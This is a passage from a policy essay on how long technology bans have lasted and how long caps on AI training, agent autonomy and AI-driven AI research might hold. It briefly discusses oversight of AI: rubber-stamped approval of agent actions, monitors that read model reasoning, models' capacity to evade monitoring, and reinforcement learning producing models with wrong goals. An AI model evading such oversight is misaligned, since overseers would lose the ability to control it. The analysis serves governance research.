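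For weapons, complete bans have worked better than partial ones. The historical summary by Scharre and Lamberth includes four modern treaties that each forbid developing, making, stockpiling and using a type of weapon. The treaties cover biological weapons, chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions, and Scharre and Lamberth rate all four as generally successful. Three other entries only regulated how armies could use a weapon, and none was a clear success. Mines appear in both groups, since a 1980 agreement that regulated their use failed and the 1997 ban mostly worked.

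They made the ratings themselves, before states left the mine treaty. But their explanation is plausible: once a war began, states that were allowed to use a weapon against some targets soon used it against others.

Staged permission has worked better outside war, where a regulator can check each application. Europe has licensed drone flights beyond the pilot's sight since 2020, and Britain licenses mitochondrial donation while still banning edits to nuclear DNA. Such a licence can be nearly as strict as a ban. AI Impacts suggests this is because the public blames regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. The FAA's delays over flights beyond the pilot's sight fit this account, but its thousands of waivers for night flights don't.

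Drafters also have to choose whether to define a ban by a technical threshold or by purpose. Scharre and Lamberth expect bans on new weapons to do better if they focus on what the weapon is for, because nobody can predict how the technical details will change. The laser protocol, which is defined by purpose, has never needed updating, unlike the technical limits on fast computers. The Mach 1 limit is a rare technical threshold that lasted.

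### When do exceptions prolong a ban?

An exception can help a ban last by satisfying the people with the best argument against it. Vermont's legislators let police use facial recognition in child exploitation cases and kept the rest of the ban. The laser protocol allows dazzlers, so armies that want to stop an approaching driver don't need it repealed. Britain's exception for mitochondrial donation removed the most sympathetic argument against its germline ban.

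These exceptions had clear limits. A rule about 37 mitochondrial genes is hard to extend to a gene for height. The exceptions to the encryption controls lacked such limits, because a bank, an insurer and a bookshop could all use the same software for the same reason. Each time officials approved one kind of customer, it became harder to refuse the next.

The number of people who qualify for waivers also matters. The FAA granted so many waivers for night drone flights that the waivers effectively replaced the ban, but it granted few for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so that ban kept restricting most pilots.

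An exception can also make it easier to excuse uses that go beyond it. The live alerts in New Orleans would have been harder to explain under a complete ban than under an ordinance that allowed some searches.

### Which norms survived a breach or a crisis?

Three kinds of norm supported these bans. People found blinding lasers and mines morally repugnant. Scientists who edited embryos or studied geoengineering risked their professional reputations. Residents who opposed facial recognition and licence plate readers mostly distrusted the police and federal agencies that would use them.

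Moral revulsion protected the mine treaty for more than two decades, but five countries left when they began to fear an invasion, even though mines were no less cruel than before. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which counts more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties between 1919 and 2019, finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic or environmental ones, and that exits peak when the world order is changing, as at the end of the Cold War. The mine exits are therefore unusual because they involve a security treaty, but their timing is typical. The norm against blinding lasers hasn't faced a comparable test.

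Professional norms have a mixed record, perhaps because a norm can grow stronger when an outsider breaks it but end when somebody the profession admires does. He Jiankui was little known, had deceived colleagues and had harmed patients, so other scientists could condemn him without losing anything themselves. The taboo on geoengineering research ended when the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, and younger scientists could then publish on the subject without looking like cranks.

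Such norms also have little hold on people who don't need the profession's approval. The founders of Make Sunsets weren't applying for university posts.

Norms based on distrust of the user work differently, because a breach by the police confirms the distrust. San Diego's council ended its licence plate programme after learning how officers had used it. Rising crime adds pressure to lift bans, though it didn't end those in Minneapolis or Portland, Oregon, and even New Orleans refused to endorse live scanning a few months after a terrorist attack. This kind of norm may last only as long as people distrust a particular police force or president, since it doesn't require them to find the technology itself repugnant.

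Memorable disasters can sustain a norm for decades. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power cite Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. It isn't clear whether such events create opposition or just give existing opponents a good example.

### What research on other policies adds

Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums has a much larger sample than any list of technology bans. It uses regression discontinuity, comparing proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Chance decides many votes within 2.5 percentage points of passing, so the two groups should be similar in other ways. After 20 years, the proposals that passed were over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force. The effect was similar across policy topics and didn't depend on how much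 a policy cost the state.

Before Freitas-Groff proposed fading attention, the economists Coate and Morris had offered a different explanation, that people who benefit from a policy adapt to it and then value it more. Freitas-Groff found no evidence of that in the referendums, but the ban on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight looks like an example. Crop-dusting pilots and balloonists had got used to drones having to yield to them, and they objected when the FAA proposed to change this.

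The study is less encouraging for technology bans than its average suggests. Policies that affected more people directly, or received more news coverage before the vote, were less persistent. As a technology gets cheaper, it affects more people and attracts more coverage, so a ban on it may get more attention over time, whereas most laws get less.

A rough comparison supports this. Just under 80% of the narrow winners were still in force after a century, an average loss of about 0.2% a year. The twelve facial recognition bans have been in force for a combined total of about 60 years, and four have ended. That is a rate of nearly 7% a year, about thirty times as high. Without the two bans with sunset clauses, the rate is still about sixteen times as high. The true gap is probably smaller, because the twelve include the best-known reversals, and legislators may repeal most unwanted laws in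 their first few years.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) also compared close results, in local votes on preserving land. Places that narrowly rejected a proposal later held about 0.5 more such votes than places that narrowly passed one. People who want to lift a ban can also try again, so a failed repeal may only delay the ban's end. In the study of congressional repeals that LegBranch describes, tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. A ban that legislators justify by an emergency could be similarly vulnerable to repeal once the emergency passes.

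All of these studies measure how long a measure remains law. A referendum result from 1920 that is still law would count as a success in the data even if everyone had stopped obeying it. The studies also cover decisions by voters and legislators, while regulators imposed several of the bans in the table and companies imposed others. The research is good evidence that repeal is usually slow, but it provides very little evidence about whether people will comply in the meantime.

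### How much depends on a few cases?

Thirteen bans are too few to tell the effects of nine features apart. Even four yes-or-no features can occur in sixteen combinations, more than the number of bans in the table. Some features also nearly always appear together. Bans with strong norms tended to be those that few people wanted to break, so either the norms or the low demand could explain why they lasted.

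The sample isn't random either. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and these thirteen are mostly famous, well-documented ones. Governments also tend to ban things when it is easy, as Tennessee did with geoengineering, so whatever made some of the lasting bans easy to pass may also have made them last.

A ban can also keep a technology expensive, as one probably did with supersonic airliners, so a long ban on an expensive technology is weak evidence that high costs make bans last.

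One way to test the conclusions is to drop the most important case behind each and see what remains.

| Conclusion | Main cases | If the most important one goes |
|---|---|---|
| Something cheap can stay rare under a ban for ten years or more | Blinding lasers, mines, edited embryos | Survives |
| Organised commercial demand tends to loosen or end a ban | Encryption, computers, business drones, AI chips | Survives |
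| A ban can stay law while people evade it | PGP, ChatGPT in Italy, live alerts in New Orleans | Survives |
| Technical thresholds go out of date | Computers, encryption keys | Rests on one case |
| A yearly rider can last for decades | Embryo research funding, edited embryos | Rests on an 11-year-old rider |
| A sunset clause makes a ban easier to lose | California, Baltimore | Rests on one case |
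| A professional norm can survive a serious breach | Edited embryos | Fails |
| Moral revulsion gives way when a military threat grows | Mines | Fails |

The test treats the cases as independent, but they aren't. The US government loosened its export controls on encryption and computers in the same few years, and some of the same companies lobbied against both. If the two count as one case, removing it leaves no support for the conclusion about technical thresholds. The conclusion about commercial demand is better supported because the business drone and AI chip cases remain, although the government could still tighten the chip controls again.

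## How long could a limit on AI autonomy or self-improvement hold?

People who want to limit advanced AI have at least three activities in mind: training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, letting AI agents act without a person's approval, and using AI to do AI research. These limits differ in who could break them, how much that would cost, and who would notice, so there is little reason to expect them to last equally long.

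| What the limit forbids | Who could break it | Cost of a breach | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute cap | A few companies and governments | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but falling fast | Intelligence agencies, chip suppliers |
| Agents acting without approval | Anyone who runs an agent | Less than nothing, because checking takes time | Usually nobody |
| AI doing AI research | Leading labs, and smaller groups on a smaller scale | Nothing extra for a lab that already has the models and chips | Employees and any evaluators inside the lab |

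The limit on training is the hardest to break. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips alone would cost $310 million to $3.1 billion. A site that large is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think governments could fairly easily find a data centre with 10,000 chips, aren't sure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

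A rule that a person must approve every action an AI agent takes would be much easier to break, because breaking it saves money. If an agent takes 500 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, every hour the agent runs requires 2.8 hours of checking. An employer could drop the check, or keep it and let the person click "approve" without reading. Outsiders would rarely find out. In the compliance model, *C* is below zero, *p* is close to zero, and demand for agents is strong. Italy's block on ChatGPT had much the same features and stopped working within days. A general approval rule could stay law for years, but it would probably stop restraining most agents within months.

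Narrower limits on autonomy could last much longer. For example, a bank could refuse to carry out an AI agent's large transfers until a named person had confirmed them. The agent couldn't make these transfers without the bank, which would gain little from breaking the limit and could lose its licence. Similarly, the rule that drones must stay within a pilot's sight has held back delivery companies for ten years, because they need the FAA's permission to operate.

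A limit on AI research by AI has to define what it forbids. A researcher who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program is already using AI to do AI research, so a complete ban would forbid something labs do every day. A partial ban needs a way to measure how much of the work AI does. If AI writes 95% of a lab's code but people choose every experiment, AI's share could be 95% or close to zero, depending on whether the measure counts code or choices of experiment.

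Detection is just as difficult, because a lab can use a model internally without ever releasing it. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public can't see what happens there. It proposes to publish how much AI research its AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the figures. These steps would raise *p*, but for now they depend on the company's consent.

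### A treaty to cap training

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft of a ban on training. The United States and China would lead it, and the draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both countries must be present at the site and approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without permission.

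The treaty sets a lower cap, 10²³ operations, on further training of models that predate it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and people had downloaded many of them. Governments couldn't take those copies back, but they could try to stop anyone from substantially improving them.

The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose that size to fit the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a model in the illegal range, but it would take a long time.

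Concentration in the chip industry makes the plan more practical. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Older chips are harder to find because some are already scattered around the world.

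Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, its closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up. They want a halt that could last decades if necessary, until researchers have a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems under control. They say governments don't yet have the political will to agree to one.

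The draft has a procedure for updating its numbers. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve, so a deadlock would favour whichever government wanted the cap to fail. Keeping the cap effective would require repeated cuts, which the industry would oppose. By contrast, officials could keep the American limit on computer exports in line with the market by raising it, which pleased the industry.

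### Why it is easier to police training than use

A model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett therefore argues that governments should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Once it was trained, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, or prove that no copies remained. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

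Training a frontier model today is hugely expensive, requires large equipment and is done by only a few firms. These same features made the supersonic ban easy to enforce. Running a leaked model is more like using PGP, which people could copy and run on their own computers.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Five are almost impossible to reverse:

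- better training methods
- a new approach to AI that needs much less computing power
- the creation of a dangerous model
- its release
- the release of AI systems that can operate and spread without human help

Most of the political obstacles look less permanent. Barnett rates lobbying by AI companies and a government's refusal to accept inspections as reversible. Dependence on AI would be harder to undo, because a society that relied on it would see more clearly what it would immediately lose by limiting AI.

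Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build another model that can. This definition matters because the treaty lets people keep using existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models available then weren't obviously capable enough to do much AI research, but Anthropic now says AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. If today's models already meet the definition, a cap on training comes too late to be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use them.

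### Why the plans would restrict research

Better methods let developers build more capable models without exceeding a cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban or monitor research that greatly improves general-purpose models, cuts the computing power they need, or lets people train them across many small sites. They would also restrict the design of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

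They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett thinks a halt would need some such restriction to last more than a few months.

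Some of the tools for enforcing a limit already exist. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers or keeping track of leading researchers. They judge that monitoring what those researchers work on would take significant effort, and that methods for controlling consumer computers don't yet have working prototypes.

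Research bans have a mixed record. Scientists held back from geoengineering research for about thirty years, but the field had few researchers and almost no commercial demand. The norm against editing embryos in the laboratory weakened, while the ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos held. A ban on AI research would have a weakness that neither of these had if AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviews with human researchers would reveal much less and a lab would need fewer people who might report a violation.

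### How long would a training cap last?

The life of a cap depends on two numbers. Let *M* be the computing power that a dangerous model needs today, divided by the cap. Let *g* be the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. After *t* years, the model needs *g*ᵗ times less computing power than it does now. It fits under the cap when *g*ᵗ = *M*, so:

*t* = log *M* / log *g*

Barnett cites estimates for *g* that range from 3 to 60, and Ho's best guess, given earlier, was 10. A cap 100 times below what a dangerous model now needs would hold for 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2 years if it is 10, and 1.1 years if it is 60. The table shows how the result changes with the cap.

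| How far the cap is below today's requirement | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The second row would apply to the proposed treaty if a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ operations today. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody knows the real figure, which is one reason they chose a low cap.

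Lowering the cap adds little time. Each tenfold cut adds 2.1 years at the slowest rate, a threefold yearly gain, and about seven months at the fastest. Each cut also makes many more harmless projects illegal. To last 20 years even at the slowest rate, the cap would have to start about 3.5 billion times below what the dangerous model requires. If that model needed 10²⁶ operations, a single H100 running at full speed would reach the cap in half a minute.

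Slowing research has a much larger effect. In the table below, the cap stays at one-hundredth of the requirement and only the rate of progress varies.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time before a dangerous model fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 11 years |
| 26% | 20 years |
| 10% | 48 years |

A limit can therefore last decades only if research slows almost to a stop by current standards. A single discovery could also remove much of the margin. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would shorten the 4.2-year margin by 1.8 years.

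The calculation could underestimate how long a limit would hold, because it is based on progress continuing at the same rate under a ban. If better methods help large models more than small ones, as research on algorithmic progress suggests, models below the cap would improve more slowly. Progress could also slow because researchers couldn't test their ideas on models above the cap. But the calculation could instead be an overestimate, because it leaves out ways to make a finished model more capable, such as letting it reason for longer.

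Falling compute requirements would also make violations harder for inspectors to detect. Once the dangerous model takes only 10²⁴ operations to train, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could train it in two years. After another year of tenfold progress, the same cluster could do it in about ten weeks. The two governments could agree to lower the cap, but that would achieve little unless inspectors could also find much smaller clusters.

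### The proposals of 2026: a waiting period

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development.

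The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

If every model had to wait before working on its successor, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. The 14-day wait will hardly slow the company unless it can build new models much faster than it does now.

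Unlike a limit measured in operations, a limit measured in days doesn't become obsolete as computing gets cheaper. But it restricts how often a lab can improve its models with the help of new ones, not how large each improvement is. Officials would also have to decide when a model counts as new, and a lab that updates its models continuously could reasonably disagree about when to start counting the days.

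Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause because its competitors hadn't made one. A law would remove much of that problem within the United States. However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside the company. A waiting period that only Anthropic observes is another voluntary promise about its main business, and its previous one held for two years and five months.

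### OpenAI's proposal: a limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on what training achieves instead of how much computing power it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes perplexity as a measure that all developers could share.

Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the average runs over a long text, then:

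loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

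OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on this code as about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), and Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

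*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers wouldn't cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limit would therefore be a moratorium that ended when developers reached the milestone instead of on a fixed date.

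A limit on AI autonomy or self-improvement could start to matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over one on training compute, because a lab can't get the same model under the limit by training it more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who similarly says that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

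Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own, but argues that pretraining loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most basic is that it doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

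| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

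Kaplan also argues that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

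Two companies' figures are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a common limit than they are, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different private code.

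Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rise 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading labs, an ability due in two years would arrive in a little under four. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers reliably, especially if a limit pushed labs to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

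Besides loss, Kaplan would track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. This would make the limit harder to avoid but also harder to define. A single number is easy to write into an agreement, but officials can keep using it long after it has stopped measuring the danger, as they did with the export limits on computers.

Neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief. As described so far, each company would test its own models on its own code and decide whether it had exceeded the limit, so competitors would have little reason to trust the result.

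### Which earlier bans are good comparisons?

Drone rules are a better guide to AI products than to AI research, because a drone delivery company has to advertise, while a lab that uses AI to improve its next model needs no customers for that work. The nearest parallel to a limit on research may be DJI's software, which kept drones away from airports until the company chose to remove the restriction. A company could just as easily remove embedded evaluators it had invited, unless a law gave them a right to stay.

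Companies want stronger AI because it makes money, and most of the danger falls on other people. In this respect, a limit on AI is more like the bans on encryption exports and commercial drone flights, which organised companies helped to end, than the bans on human cloning, which few people want.

Regulators could enforce a training cap at the few factories that make AI chips and the very large data centres that use them, a chokepoint that the encryption controls lacked. But chip companies, unlike fertility clinics, would earn more if the cap failed. Chinese manufacturers also make a growing share of the chips used in China, so a cap would need Chinese inspectors as well as American ones.

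Scher and colleagues regard one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere as a complete failure, so even small risks of a breach add up. If ten organisations each had an independent 1% chance per year of training a dangerous model, the chance that none did so in 20 years would be only 13%. Supporters of the treaty would hope to detect and stop a violation before training finished.

### Would it take a police state?

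In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies, disputes the common objection that only a worldwide police state could halt AI for decades. He argues that bans and heavy regulation have stopped progress in single industries while the rest of society carried on.

Nuclear power and human challenge trials support this view. Ordinary regulation and ethics boards have restrained them for decades, without a world government or searches of private homes.

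Heninger's argument is stronger if restraint slows research even without a strict research ban, as it seems to have done in nuclear power. If AI companies couldn't profit from larger models, investors would pay fewer people to look for better ways to train them. Efficiency gains might then fall from tenfold a year towards 26% a year, the rate at which a hundredfold margin lasts 20 years.

The main reply is that none of these technologies has fallen in cost as fast as AI. If efficiency doubled every 18 months, roughly the pace of computers in the 1990s, a cap with a hundredfold margin would last about ten years, but if efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would last only two. Nuclear reactors also differ from AI in that they can't be downloaded, and one country's decision to build them didn't defeat the purpose of another's restraint.

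Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty's powers to monitor training and track researchers. But they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because the winner could gain unrivalled power. They compare data centre inspections to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. They would rather not extend monitoring to consumer computers, because they doubt that governments could do it and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

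How soon that choice would arise depends on the same rate of progress. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that training time and chip speed stay constant.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3-fold | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 26% | 28 | 40 |

Inspectors could limit their visits to data centres for a generation at the slowest rate, or about four years at the fastest, before they had any reason to inspect people's homes.
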